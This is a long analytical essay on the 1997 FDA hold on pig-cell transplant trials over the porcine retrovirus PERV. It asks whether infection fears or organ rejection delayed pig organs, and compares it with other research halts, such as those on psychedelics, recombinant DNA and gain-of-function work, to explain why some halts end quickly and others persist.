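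Ronald Desrosiers, a Harvard microbiologist, thought all of them might be infected. He said that without more laboratory work, he would not transplant tissue carrying a known infectious agent. William Lawrence, of the organisation that runs the American transplant waiting list, replied that 60,000 people were on it and said, "Ten people are going to die as we discuss this issue today." The panel's chairman, the surgeon Hugh Auchincloss, didn't want to deny patients something helpful because of an unproven danger, but admitted that without data the members had "moved into the realm of opinion".

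Lawrence's point was weaker than it sounded, because lifting the hold that afternoon would not have saved any of the ten. Many of the halted treatments were for brain diseases, which donated organs can't treat, and the liver machine was meant to keep patients alive until a human organ arrived or their own liver recovered. His argument is stronger against a long halt, which would delay the development of pig organs that could shorten the waiting list.

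Desrosiers had a reasonable case for caution, but he offered no clear way to get the missing information. Kathryn Zoon, who ran the FDA's biologics centre, called this a chicken-and-egg problem and asked whether to stop and wait for data or to move forward. The panel generally thought some trials could proceed while researchers studied animals and the patients already treated. This was a sensible compromise, because those patients could provide data without putting anyone new at risk, and small trials with close follow-up would add more.

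### How long the hold lasted

The FDA acted on this advice within weeks. Seachrist reported from a federal workshop on animal transplants, held on 21 and 22 January 1998, that the agency was lifting the hold "on an ad hoc basis", which fits the usual procedure of releasing one application at a time. Diacrin, a company in Charlestown, Massachusetts, was already transplanting pig nerve cells. The dates below are the earliest by which trade or press reports describe each treatment as back in trials. The FDA may have released some of them earlier.

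| Treatment | Status after the hold began |
|---|---|
| Diacrin, Parkinson's disease | Transplanting by late January 1998; an 18-patient Phase II/III trial began that year |
| Diacrin, Huntington's disease | Transplanting by late January 1998; Phase I finishing early that year |
| Diacrin, epilepsy | Phase I under way by 26 January 1998 |
| HepatAssist, pig liver cells in a machine | In early December 1997, expected to enter late-phase trials within two months |

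The epilepsy date, 26 January, comes from BioCentury's *Pig cell implants* (1998) and is 102 days after the hold began. The HepatAssist entry is weaker evidence because it rests on a company forecast, and those are often optimistic. The forecast appeared in the Financial Times' *Clinical trials for 'bioartifical liver'* (1997) while the hold was still in force. Still, it suggests that the company didn't expect a long wait.

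A later review, *Revolutionizing medicine*, also says that the moratorium ended the year after it began. The formal approvals came after the trials were released from hold. According to Pink Sheet's *Xenotransplantation*, the FDA's full advisory committee unanimously endorsed the subcommittee's report on 30 July 1998, when Diacrin had already been treating patients for about half a year. The government finished its guideline in January 2001. Using the endorsement or the guideline to date the end of the halt would overstate its length by six months or three years, respectively.

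The hold doesn't seem to have deterred Diacrin's investors. In early 1998 existing shareholders bought another $9.5 million of stock. Seachrist (1998) reports that the company had started the year with $30 million and was raising more because its trials were getting larger. It planned to start injecting pig liver cells into patients with hepatitis and cirrhosis that spring. According to Pihl-Carey, the Parkinson's trial that began in 1998 was randomised, double-blind and placebo-controlled, a much more demanding study than the 12-patient safety trial before it.

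Not every later stoppage should count against the 1997 order. Diacrin also tested pig cells in five stroke patients, and two of them had seizures. PBS reports that the company and the FDA immediately stopped that trial until they could find out whether the cells had caused the seizures. The seizures would have justified a halt even if PERV had never been discovered.

When the FDA lifted its hold on the first trials, most of the reason for it remained. PERV could still infect human cells, and nobody knew whether it could infect patients. Officials had decided that tests, follow-up and honest consent forms made small trials acceptable despite that uncertainty. The hold ended before the concern behind it was resolved, whereas people fear that an AI pause would continue after the reason for it was gone. This doesn't settle whether the FDA was right to take the risk, and Desrosiers could fairly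 have said that the agency had learned very little in three months.

### Restrictions with slower exits

Hawthorne, Pierson and colleagues (2025), in *International Xenotransplantation Association (IXA) Position Paper on the History, Current Status*, write that the virus findings led to a moratorium in the United States, Australia, Britain and several other places. That is true only if "moratorium" covers some very different measures.

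| Measure | Exit condition | End |
|---|---|---|
| British case-by-case approval, from 1997 | Satisfy a special authority about each trial | Government closed the authority in 2006 |
| Bach's call for an American moratorium, early 1998 | Public deliberation and a national oversight body | The FDA never adopted it |
| Council of Europe assembly's call, January 1999 | An agreed strategy for handling the risks | Never became a binding European ban |
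| FDA guidance against primate sources, April 1999 | Enough information about the risks, and public discussion | No end date; the FDA still excluded primates in 2022 |
| Australian moratorium, 2004 | Review after five years | December 2009 |

Bach and several colleagues, including Harvey Fineberg of Harvard, argued for a moratorium in *Nature Medicine*, and Bach repeated the argument at the January workshop. Daniel Salomon of the Scripps Research Institute said at the workshop that he agreed with everything in the paper except its conclusion, because public discussion of the risks was already happening and didn't require a moratorium. LeRoy Walters, who directed the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, proposed a registry of participants and a national body to review trials in public, both of which could operate while trials continued.

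Some participants wanted a national advisory committee in place before trials continued. In January 2001 the guideline still listed the committee among policies under development, so a moratorium on those terms would have lasted at least three years, compared with about three months for the FDA's hold. The ethicists were right that the public had a stake in the decision, but it would have been a mistake to make patients wait for a committee that nobody had a deadline to create.

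The assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of legislators from its member countries, could only make recommendations. It asked governments to adopt a legally binding moratorium on all transplants of animal material into patients, and to study the ethical and medical questions before trials went ahead. The governments' representatives set up a working party that year, which reported in 2003, according to Hawthorne and colleagues. Each country decided for itself whether to hold off on trials until the report came out.

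British caution began before the London paper appeared in March 1997, though the finding strengthened it. In January an official advisory group had recommended against human trials until more was known about infection and other risks, and the government set up an authority to examine each proposal. The authority could have approved a good application at any time, but companies couldn't predict what evidence would satisfy it.

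The FDA's primate guidance is the longest-lasting of these measures. In it, the agency told sponsors not to submit trials using monkey or ape organs until there was enough scientific information about the risks, and warned that it would place inadequate applications on clinical hold. *Revolutionizing medicine* calls this a prohibition, which is slightly too strong because guidance isn't binding. BioCentury's *Xenotransplant safety* (1999) more accurately said that the FDA had "effectively" put a hold on such trials.

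The evidence against using primates as donors was also stronger than the evidence against using pigs. Patients who had received baboon livers carried scattered baboon cells and, with them, three baboon viruses. One of these, simian foamy virus, can infect people persistently. A group of 44 virologists opposed using primates, as did the American Society of Transplant Physicians and some of the companies running animal transplant trials. In 2004 the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Xenotransplantation recommended against considering primates at all, and in 2022 the FDA briefing described their exclusion as settled, citing the similarity between HIV and its monkey relative, SIV.

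This restriction had lasted at least 23 years, with no expiry date, and nobody had precisely defined the condition for lifting it. Even so, it seems to have done little harm. Companies had already turned to pigs, and chimpanzees were too scarce to supply a transplant programme. Researchers therefore had little reason to gather the information that might have justified lifting it. A halt's age alone is poor evidence that the reason for it no longer holds, and the original reason for this one still looks sound.

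Australia's moratorium was the only one of the five with a fixed term. The country's medical research council adopted it in 2004, seven years after the London paper, and decided in December 2009 to let trials proceed under regulation. The halt therefore ended on time, but ending a ban does not by itself produce a company or a treatment that is ready for patients. The trials that Hawthorne and colleagues describe for 2010 to 2020 took place in New Zealand, Argentina, China and the United States, not Australia.

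None of these national measures contained the risk of infection, because patients could travel. Hawthorne's group counts 29 study protocols for animal transplants between 1995 and 2010 in 12 countries, nine of which had no specific national rules in line with the World Health Organization's guidance. Doctors in Moscow reportedly gave cells from rabbit pancreases to hundreds of people with diabetes and published almost nothing about how they fared. In 2004 the World Health Assembly urged countries to allow such trials only where effective regulation existed. That year the American committee warned about "xenotourists" who would come home from foreign clinics, not tell their doctors about the transplant, and perhaps give blood. A strict halt in one country may make this problem worse, because its patients may go to places that don't monitor them.

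According to *Revolutionizing medicine*, by the late 1990s many countries had restricted further human experiments until work in monkeys and baboons gave a "reasonable expectation for success". In December 2000 an international board proposed a threshold: 60% of the animals should survive in good health for at least three months with a pig organ keeping them alive. This condition had little to do with the virus, so even a perfect test for PERV would not have helped meet it.

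## Was it the virus or organ rejection that kept pig organs out of patients?

Surgeons first put a genetically modified pig organ into a living patient in January 2022, almost 25 years after the London finding on PERV. The virus is the usual explanation for the wait. *Revolutionizing medicine* claims that fear of pig infections led to a moratorium that stopped clinical and research work for more than 15 years, until modern gene editing arrived. The other explanation is that the organs didn't work, because the recipient's immune system destroyed them and the drugs that might have prevented this were dangerous.

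Most of the evidence points to organ rejection. The virus delayed the field somewhat and cost it some money, but probably accounts for only a small part of the 25 years.

### How the body destroys a pig organ

Humans, apes and baboons lack alpha-gal, a sugar on pig cells, and have antibodies that attack it. When human blood flows through a pig kidney, those antibodies attach to the sugar on the vessel walls and activate both the clotting system and complement, a group of blood proteins that attack foreign cells. The lining of the vessels breaks down, clots block them, and the organ dies within minutes or hours, which is called hyperacute rejection. *Porcine endogenous retrovirus (PERV) was not transmitted from transplanted porcine endothelial cells* (Martin, Steinhoff and colleagues, 1998), a paper by a German and Russian team, describes a baboon that rejected a pig heart in 40 minutes.

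Surgeons ran into organ rejection long before anyone worried about PERV. Hawthorne and colleagues recount that the first recorded transplant of a pig heart into a person, in London in 1968, ended in hyperacute rejection, as did the transplant of a sheep heart in Houston at about the same time. Further pig hearts failed in Poland in 1992 and in India in 1997, where police arrested the surgeon after his patient died. Organs from other primates, which lack alpha-gal, did better. *The potential advantages of transplanting organs from pig to man* (Groth, 2007) reports that some kidneys from these primates worked in patients for several months.

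In the early 1990s, Imutran gave its pigs a human gene for a protein that restrains complement. This usually prevented hyperacute rejection when monkeys and baboons received the pigs' organs, and one kidney still looked normal under the microscope after 78 days. But many organs failed early from a slower form of rejection that attacked their blood vessels, and many recipients died from the high doses of drugs needed to suppress their immune systems. Groth, a transplant surgeon, reports the conclusion that the technology was not ready for clinical trials.

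In 2002 and 2003, two groups cloned pigs without the gene for alpha-gal. Baboons did not hyperacutely reject organs from these pigs, and some of the organs worked for a few months. Then most of them developed thrombotic microangiopathy, in which clots form in the smallest blood vessels and starve the tissue. Pig vessels control primate clotting poorly, so researchers planned to add a human gene that inhibits clotting.

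The baboon results below come from Martin's team, Groth and the studies that McGregor and colleagues cite.

| Reported | Pig organ transplanted into baboons | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Heart | 40 minutes |
| 2000 | Heart with a human complement-restraining gene | Over one month |
| 2005 | Hearts and kidneys without alpha-gal | A few months at best |
| 2015 | Kidney | 136 days |

All of these results except the first are better than typical, and the 136 days were a record for an organ that kept its recipient alive. In December 2000 the international board had asked for three months' survival in 60% of animals. The record was about six weeks longer than that, but in only one baboon. Probably no one could have met the board's threshold in 2000, or even in 2005, whatever regulators thought about PERV.

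### Money and regulation around 2000

Pig organ research lost support at the end of the 1990s. Groth attributes this to disappointing results in animals and the risk of PERV. Regulators wanted virus tests and lifelong monitoring, which made the work more expensive even though a transplanted organ might last only a month.

In 2000 the Swiss drug company Novartis closed its British subsidiary Imutran and moved the pig research into a joint venture in Massachusetts. The virus and organ rejection were both good reasons to cut spending, and an outsider can't tell from the decision which mattered more. But companies paid for the infection work when they thought they had a treatment, as Diacrin's return to trials after the 1997 hold shows.

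Xenotransplantation research continued during the 15 years when it is claimed to have stopped. Scientists made the first pigs without alpha-gal in that period, about five years after the London paper. This required cloning, and nobody had cloned an adult mammal before Dolly the sheep in 1996, so even with generous funding they could hardly have made the pigs much sooner.

Transplants of pig cells offer another test, because they avoid some of the problems of whole organs and several countries permitted them while PERV was still a concern. Hawthorne's group describes the results. In New Zealand, 12 people with Parkinson's disease received pig brain cells sealed in capsules, and few if any changed noticeably. Pig islets, the clusters of pancreatic cells that make insulin, did somewhat better. Among 14 people with type 1 diabetes, they reduced dangerous drops in blood sugar but did not improve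 HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over several weeks. HbA1c did improve in a later study of eight people in Argentina, and 22 patients in China needed less insulin.

None of these cell transplants has become a standard treatment, even though they were allowed to go ahead. We would expect this if biology was the main obstacle. The evidence isn't conclusive, because small companies ran some of the trials and might have achieved more with better funding, and concern about the virus may have discouraged funders.

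### What happened to people exposed to the virus

The main evidence that PERV might not infect patients came in 1999, when Khazal Paradis and colleagues published a search for the virus in 160 people who had received living pig tissue up to 12 years earlier. Groth reports that the researchers found no evidence of transmission in any of the patients.

That was reassuring, but it lowered the highest plausible infection rate only from about 3%, based on the 100 or so people tested by December 1997, to 1.9%. Many patients had also had only brief contact with pig tissue, such as when a machine passed their blood through it outside the body, and very few had lived with anything like a whole pig organ.

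The studies of islet cells added longer follow-up. The Argentine patients showed no sign of PERV after up to 600 days, and neither did the 22 in China. Adding these 30 people to Paradis's 160 lowers the upper limit on the infection rate only to 1.6%, assuming everyone had the same exposure. The Argentine islets were in capsules that separate the pig cells from the patient's own, so that study was probably a fairly weak test of whether PERV can infect people.

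Animal studies gave conflicting evidence on whether PERV could infect other species. Martin and colleagues injected baboons with ten million pig cells each and gave most of them a drug that suppresses immunity. They tested 15 baboons one to two years later and found no PERV, using a method that could detect a single pig cell among at least 100,000 baboon cells. But the drug had not lowered the baboons' natural antibodies against pig cells, so the injected cells may have survived for only a few days. In 2000 another group reported PERV transmission to mice that lacked working immune systems.

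The risk also depends on the pig. McGregor's group reports that cells from several common farm breeds did not produce lasting infection of human cells even under the most favourable laboratory conditions, whereas cells from most miniature pigs could infect them. In one sequenced Duroc pig, every copy of PERV examined was defective. Some pigs also lack PERV-C, a type that can't infect human cells itself but can combine with PERV-A to make a virus that infects them more efficiently. HIV drugs also work against PERV in the laboratory, so doctors would have something to try if a patient caught it.

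By 2018 nobody had documented a human infection with the virus. The evidence had considerably weakened the reason for the 1997 hold but had not refuted it. The remaining uncertainty was mostly about whole organs, and following up patients who had received pig cells could not resolve it.

### Removing the virus

In 2015 Luhan Yang and colleagues used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disable PERV throughout the DNA of pig cells. They altered the gene for the enzyme the virus needs to copy itself. In 2017 Dong Niu and colleagues reported live pigs with the same kind of edits.

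The editing was impressive, but experts disagreed about whether it was necessary. McGregor's group worried about abnormal chromosomes in some edited cells and wanted more study of the live pigs. *Porcine to Human Heart Transplantation*, a 2017 review, judged the PERV risk small and unlikely to delay heart transplants, and suggested that breeding out PERV-C might make the editing unnecessary. The International Xenotransplantation Association had taken a similar position on trials of pig cells. According to *Immune Modulation in Xenotransplantation*, it asked researchers to choose pigs without PERV-C and with low activity of the other two types, and then to test the recipients, but it did not ask them to eliminate the virus.

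Gene editing mattered more for rejection than for infection. Once researchers could change many genes in one pig, they could remove several of the sugars that human antibodies attack and add human genes that restrain complement, clotting and inflammation. *Revolutionizing medicine* is right that gene editing helped bring pig organs to patients, but wrong to treat it as the solution to an infection problem.

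### Hearts, and the wrong virus

In January 2022, a patient received a pig heart at the University of Maryland. He had spent 60 days immobile in hospital on a machine that did the work of his heart and lungs. The FDA allowed the operation under expanded access, which lets a seriously ill patient have an experimental treatment outside a normal trial.

The heart worked well for 49 days and then began to fail. His doctors found that porcine cytomegalovirus had become active in it and that antibodies against pig tissue were rising in his blood. Unlike PERV, this virus isn't part of the pig's inherited DNA, so farmers can in principle keep it out of a herd.

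The case weakens both sides' arguments a little. A pig virus may have helped to kill the patient, which counts against the view that the infection problem was exaggerated. But the rules written after 1997 concentrated on PERV, and this was a different virus, which careful breeding and more sensitive testing could have caught. It harmed the recipient's new heart, and Hawthorne's group doesn't report that it spread to anyone else.

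A second Maryland patient, aged 58, received a pig heart in September 2023. The heart worked very well at first, but after a few weeks antibodies against it rose despite extra treatment, and he died 40 days after the operation. So rejection probably contributed to both deaths, and no comparable infection could explain the second.

### Kidneys since 2024

Surgeons had more freedom to experiment with kidneys because a patient whose transplant fails can return to dialysis. They began with brain-dead people whose families agreed to let doctors maintain the body for research. In 2021 and 2022, pig kidneys in these recipients produced urine without hyperacute rejection, although one pair developed minor clotting in small vessels.

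In March 2024, doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital transplanted a pig kidney into a living 62-year-old man. He died 52 days later, presumably from an abnormal heart rhythm, with the kidney still working and no sign of infection from the pig. Another recipient that year, at NYU Langone Health, lost the kidney after about six weeks because of low blood pressure.

Tim Andrews, 66, did much better. He received a pig kidney in Boston in January 2025 and lived without dialysis for 271 days. Mint's *Pig kidney keeps 66-year-old man off dialysis for 9 months* puts his chance of getting a human kidney within five years at 9%, and his risk of dying or leaving the waiting list at more than 40%.

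His doctors successfully treated an early attack by immune cells. After about six months, they reduced his drugs because he had an infection, and the kidney then developed inflammation and damage to its small blood vessels, according to Daily Tribune's *Pig Kidney Bridge to Human Transplant Marks Medical First* (2026). Accounts of the cause differ. Kounang (2026) wrote in *The first ‘across the bridge’* that his body had rejected the organ. International Business Times' *Genetically Engineered Pig Kidneys Show Success In Human Transplant Trials* reports that doctors found no sign that rejection had caused the decline, and HealthDay's *Pig Kidney Kept Man Alive For A Year* (2026) attributes the damage to blood clots. Either way, the damage sounds like the small-vessel damage that destroyed pig organs in baboons twenty years earlier.

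Andrews received a human kidney in January 2026, 82 days after surgeons removed the pig one. He had made no new antibodies that would endanger the human kidney. Kounang reports that he now takes about a third of the immunosuppressants he needed with the pig kidney, which gives some idea of how much stronger the immune barrier still is between species than between people.

The latest results are better still. In September, eGenesis, the company that made Andrews's kidney, reported that three of its first five patients had gone more than eight months without dialysis. Two of the five had since received human kidneys. In November, eGenesis announced that Molly Falco, 58, had become the first person to pass a year with a pig kidney, and that a sixth patient had received one of its kidneys. These are a company's results from a handful of patients, with no comparison group, but surgeons in 1997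 had nothing close to a pig kidney that works for a year.

### The trials, and which pigs still carry PERV

Four formal trials of whole organs were under way or planned in late 2026, three by United Therapeutics and one by eGenesis.

| Trial | Organ and edits | Edits against PERV | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXPAND | Kidney, 10 edits | None described | Under way at two centres |
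| EXTEND | Kidney with pig thymus, 1 edit | None described | First transplant announced on 20 November |
| EXPRESS | Heart, 10 edits | None described | To begin at one centre |
| RESTORE | Kidney, 69 edits | Yes | 33 patients, due to start in early 2027 |

Most of eGenesis's edits target the virus. Of the 69 edits, three remove sugars and seven add human genes, which leaves 59 for PERV, close to the 60 or so copies that Denner says a pig usually has. The company uses Yucatan miniature pigs, and PERV from miniature pigs infects human cells most often, so eGenesis had more reason than some competitors to edit it.

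United Therapeutics lists six added human genes and four disabled pig genes in its ten-edit pigs. The added genes help the human body accept the organ, and the disabled ones reduce rejection or limit the organ's growth. Its one-edit pig lacks only alpha-gal. PERV isn't among the listed edits for either pig, so both presumably still have the copies they inherited. Some of those copies may be defective, and the company may have selected pigs without PERV-C, but it hasn't removed the virus the way eGenesis has.

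The FDA has evidently accepted monitoring for the virus instead of requiring its elimination. People in EXTEND have 24 weeks of close follow-up and then checks for the rest of their lives, including tests for infections from the pig. The first two transplants must be 12 weeks apart. After the first six patients have reached 12 weeks, an independent committee will decide whether the study should continue, and the company plans to show the FDA the data before it adds more hospitals. The agency already required pig testing and patient follow-up in 1997, so the basic condition for trials has changed little.

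This also means that we can learn almost nothing about PERV from the most successful kidneys so far. Doctors found no pig viruses in Andrews, but his kidney came from a pig whose PERV had been disabled. Patients in EXPAND and EXTEND will be more informative because they may live for years with organs from pigs that still have the virus. United Therapeutics gave no results from EXPAND in its November announcement.

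### How many years did the halts add?

The American hold of 1997 interrupted no trial of whole organs, so it had almost no direct effect on the development of pig hearts and kidneys for transplant. Any real delay must have come indirectly, from investors who left, authorities that were slow to approve anything, or researchers who chose another field.

One way to estimate that delay is to count from when the organs were good enough to try. If the kidney that lasted 136 days in 2015 marks the earliest reasonable date, about six and a half years passed before the Maryland heart transplant. Regulation can't explain that whole gap, because companies still had to combine the right edits in one pig, improve the drugs and build clean facilities. The Maryland case suggests that the facilities needed to be even cleaner. If concern about PERV caused a third of the gap, it delayed transplants by about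 two years.

One objection is that with more money in the field, what happened in 2015 might have happened sooner. EXTEND gives this some support, because researchers had already tested its combination of a pig without alpha-gal and transplanted pig thymus in baboons in 2005. Groth cites their report of much longer kidney survival. With enough funding, a surgeon willing to take the risk might have tried the combination in a patient by 2010. The kidney would probably have failed within months, but surgeons have learned a lot from failed kidneys since 2024 and could have started learning earlier.

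However, the anti-rejection drugs available in 2005 were worse. Both Maryland heart transplants relied on newer antibodies that block a signal between immune cells. According to a 2016 study in McGregor's references, one such antibody was critical to the long survival of pig hearts in primates. Without these drugs, early trials might have led to a series of quick deaths and frightened investors more than PERV did.

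A reasonable central guess is that the virus delayed pig organs by two years, including indirect effects, though anything from zero to about eight years is plausible. The formal halts probably account for less than one year. These estimates depend heavily on what investors would have done without the virus, which nobody can observe, but even eight years is only about a third of the 25-year wait.

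A stricter condition could have delayed transplants more than the halts did. The first kidney from a pig with its PERV disabled reached a living patient in March 2024, 26 months after the first Maryland heart. If the FDA had required eliminating the virus, nobody could have met the condition before 2017, and the EXPAND and EXTEND trials would still need a different pig.

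## Why do some halts end within months and others last for decades?

The FDA began releasing pig-cell trials from its 1997 hold after about three months, but its 1999 guidance against transplanting primate organs was still in force 23 years later. The FDA issued both under the same rules and in response to the same kind of danger, so official caution alone can't explain why one lasted so much longer. The table compares these two halts with Australia's moratorium on animal transplants and the two main legal restrictions on psychedelics.

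| Halt | Exit condition | Expiry date | Who can lift it | Deadline for a decision | Route to the missing evidence during the halt | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA hold on pig trials, 1997 | PERV tests for pig tissue and patients, follow-up, new consent forms | None | FDA, one application at a time | 30 days after a complete response (Congress added this duty five weeks into the hold) | Laboratory work and earlier patients | About 3 months for the first trials |
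| Australian moratorium, 2004 | Review by the medical research council | After five years | The council | End of the five years | Animal studies and trials abroad | 5 years |
| FDA guidance on primate organs, 1999 | "Sufficient scientific information" about the risks, and public discussion | None | FDA, with advice from a federal committee | None | Animal studies and people already exposed, but no new patients | At least 23 years |
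| Schedule I, 1970 | An accepted medical use, in practice | None for a permanent listing | Attorney General, after a health department evaluation, or Congress | None for a petition; 90 days once a drug has FDA approval and a health department recommendation | Trials, under expensive rules | 56 years so far |
| UN Convention of 1971 | A WHO assessment and a vote for looser control | None | Two-thirds of the UN drugs commission | None | Trials by authorised researchers | In force for 50 years so far |

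Two of the five halts have ended, and both required someone to make a decision by a known time. This suggests that deadlines may help end halts, but the same pattern would occur by chance one time in ten if deadlines made no difference. Expiry dates don't explain why some halts were shorter, because the shortest had none. Access to evidence doesn't explain it either, because researchers could lawfully do at least some of the necessary work in every case.

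### Blame

Officials can expect hearings and headlines if they permit a trial that kills someone, but if they delay a good treatment, they seldom hear from the patients it would have helped, most of whom never learn that they missed anything.

AI Impacts (2023) describes the obstacles to human challenge trials, in which researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease. In the United States, an ethics committee called an institutional review board can stop such a trial. The board gets little of the credit for a discovery but much of the blame for a scandal. It doesn't have to justify a refusal, and researchers can't appeal. During the Covid pandemic, 38,000 people volunteered for challenge trials, but the first one started only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

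AI Impacts estimates that faster challenge trials could have shortened the American pandemic by two months and prevented 90,000 to 110,000 deaths. A second method in the same study, which compares monthly deaths before and after the vaccines, gives about 20,000. Both figures are rough, but even the lower one far exceeds the number of volunteers who could plausibly have died in such trials.

This explanation fits the primate guidance well, because companies had moved on to pigs and an FDA official who reopened the question would have taken a risk for almost no one's benefit. It fits the 1997 hold badly, because companies had patients ready to treat. Seachrist reports that at the December meeting the FDA's deputy commissioner, Mary Pendergast, said that unnecessary regulation would slow progress for patients, and that the agency must "have the courage to say no" if the risks were too great.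 Her panel included a man from the organisation that ran the transplant waiting list.

The FDA risked similar blame for an infection from either animal, so fear of blame alone can't explain why one halt was so much shorter. Such fear probably matters most when nobody is pressing for an answer.

### The burden of proof

In all five cases, the people who wanted to resume research had to argue for it, while officials could keep the halt in place by doing nothing. How long the halt lasted depended on what the applicants had to show.

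In 1997, a competent laboratory could tell whether its test for PERV worked, but primate researchers had no comparable target. The FDA didn't specify how much information would be enough, and it left advice on whether, and under what conditions, anyone could use primate organs to a federal committee that did not yet exist. BioCentury warned at the time that companies might face regulatory uncertainty until the agency explained its thinking. The 18-member committee eventually met, as BioCentury's *Xenotransplantation committee holds first meeting* reports, and in 2004 it recommended against using primates.

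Some of the FDA's concerns were specific enough to work on. For example, many captive primates were only one or two generations removed from the wild, and breeders could not guarantee that they were free of dangerous infections. A breeder could have tried to raise a cleaner colony, but the FDA had not said that a clean colony would be enough, and few investors would pay for one without that assurance.

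Psychedelic researchers had a clearer target, because FDA approval would establish an accepted medical use. But getting approval was very expensive, and the DEA changed its rules for establishing accepted medical use without approval several times.

The burden is heaviest when a halt blocks the evidence needed to end it. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives the example of solar geoengineering, a proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight away. Opponents object to experiments partly because nobody has shown that the method is safe, but they have also prevented, without needing a law, even small experiments that could help to show it. None of the five halts in the table was quite so circular, though Schedule I came close for researchers without much money.

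When a halt has an expiry date, those who want it to continue have to get it renewed. In Australia, officials had to decide again after five years. The DEA's 1985 emergency listing of MDMA also had a time limit, but the agency replaced it with a permanent listing, so an expiry date does not guarantee that a halt will end.

### People and money leave

A technology that nobody uses also stops improving. According to AI Impacts, the cost per kilowatt of nuclear plants at first followed the usual pattern, falling by a constant fraction each time total capacity doubled. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) reports that American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s,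 and cost nine times as much. The United States never banned nuclear power, but it came close to a moratorium in practice.

Psychedelic research also lost suppliers. Sandoz, the main one, withdrew four years before Congress created Schedule I in 1970, and Rick Strassman later spent 18 months looking for a source of DMT. The loss of suppliers therefore helps explain why the freeze lasted so long, but the 1970 Act caused only part of that loss.

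The pig-cell companies were more patient. Genzyme and Diacrin were both still in their joint programme after the hold. Seachrist reports that Genzyme had agreed to fund the first $10 million of the programme and 75% of the rest. Investors reacted much more strongly to bad results. Osborne reports that Diacrin's shares lost 39% in a day when early data from its Parkinson's trial showed no difference in improvement between patients given pig cells and the control group.

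The halt had interrupted Diacrin's work for about three months, which a company with cash reserves can survive. A three-year halt might have put it out of business. So departures from the field explain why a long halt leads to an even longer period of inactivity better than they explain why the halt was long in the first place.

### Stigma

The general public and people with kidney disease still name animal infections as their leading safety concern, even though much of the evidence for that concern no longer holds. A conference review, *What's Hot and What's New in Xenotransplantation From the Young Investigator Committee*, reports no sign of transmission of the pig virus PERV and concludes that infection does not appear to be a main barrier to treating patients at present.

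This fear hasn't stopped the current kidney trials. The FDA judges each application on its data, and a trial needs only a few dozen willing patients, so a company can proceed while most people remain nervous.

Stigma did more damage to psychedelics than to xenotransplantation because supporters of psychedelics needed the goodwill of more people. A researcher had to persuade a university, a funder and a drug manufacturer, any of which could refuse for the sake of its reputation. The claim that LSD damages chromosomes lost most of its support within four years, but the drug stayed in the same legal class as heroin. Stigma doesn't explain the whole difference, though, because LSD also had real risks and disappointing trial results.

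A scientific taboo can also end abruptly. Climate scientists avoided publishing on geoengineering until 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo. Two years later the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold, according to AI Impacts. Papers take few resources to produce, however, and opponents continued to obstruct experiments.

### How many people have to agree

One agency could lift the 1997 hold on xenotransplantation trials, but loosening controls on a drug under the 1971 Convention takes two-thirds of the UN drugs commission, or 36 of its 53 votes. That majority is hard to reach. In December 2020, the commission voted 27 to 25 to remove cannabis from the strictest category of the older narcotics treaty, nearly two years after the WHO had recommended it. That treaty requires only a simple majority. Under the two-thirds rule, the proposal would have fallen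 nine votes short.

Requiring many votes limits how fast a halt can end, but a halt that one office controls can last just as long if nobody there has a reason to act. The FDA, for example, could have withdrawn its primate guidance without asking Congress or any other country. National laws can also change quickly. Germany's parliament extended the lives of its nuclear plants in 2010 and voted to close them all the next year.

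The cases suggest that a halt is short only if someone is willing to apply to resume, the applicant knows how to meet the condition for resuming, and an official has to reply. All three were true for pig-cell companies in 1997. None was true for primate researchers for most of the period, but they also had the weakest case for resuming, so it would be wrong to treat the length of their halt as a failure of design.

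### Why long halts are easier to find

Psychedelic research and pig organ transplantation became standard examples of research halts because their halts lasted so long. A halt that ends within a few months gives historians little to explain, and most people soon forget it.

To see how much this can distort a sample, suppose governments begin 100 halts, spread evenly over a century. Ninety last six months and ten last 40 years. The short halts add up to 45 years in force and the long ones to 400, so on a random day, about nine in ten of the halts in force will be long, on average. A list of those halts could suggest that halts rarely end, even though 90 of the 100 end after six months.

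Three other halts help to correct the picture, although one of them is usually cited for the opposite lesson.

**Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975.** In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They worried that the experiments could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or genes from viruses that cause tumours. Their letter also called for an international meeting early the next year, so the scientists had a date by which to reconsider. At Asilomar, California, in February 1975, about 140 people agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk, including the use of weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside a laboratory, but they still ruled out some of the most dangerous experiments.

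The moratorium lasted about seven months. Nobody had shown that the experiments were safe, but the participants had found a way to work without that proof. Most of them wanted to do the experiments themselves, so their quick decision was not necessarily a good one. Soon afterwards, however, outsiders also decided that the work could go ahead. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier kinds of recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT for three months, then extended the halt. After a board of local residents reviewed the evidence, the city allowed the work in early 1977 under slightly stricter rules than the federal ones.

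**Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017.** Gain-of-function experiments give a virus new abilities, sometimes to learn how a natural strain might become more dangerous. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause also affected about 20 existing projects, but the National Institutes of Health later exempted around half of them.

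The government would lift the pause only once it had a new policy for reviewing such research. It commissioned a study of the risks and benefits and consulted its biosecurity advisers. In January 2017 the White House published guidance on the reviews that departments would need. The health department adopted its own review process in December, and funding became available again the same day, after three years and two months. Researchers could not have shortened those last eleven months by doing experiments, because they were waiting for officials to write a procedure.

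The pause in federal funding for gain-of-function research had no expiry date, yet it ended while many scientists still thought the research too dangerous. In May 2025, a presidential order again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy.

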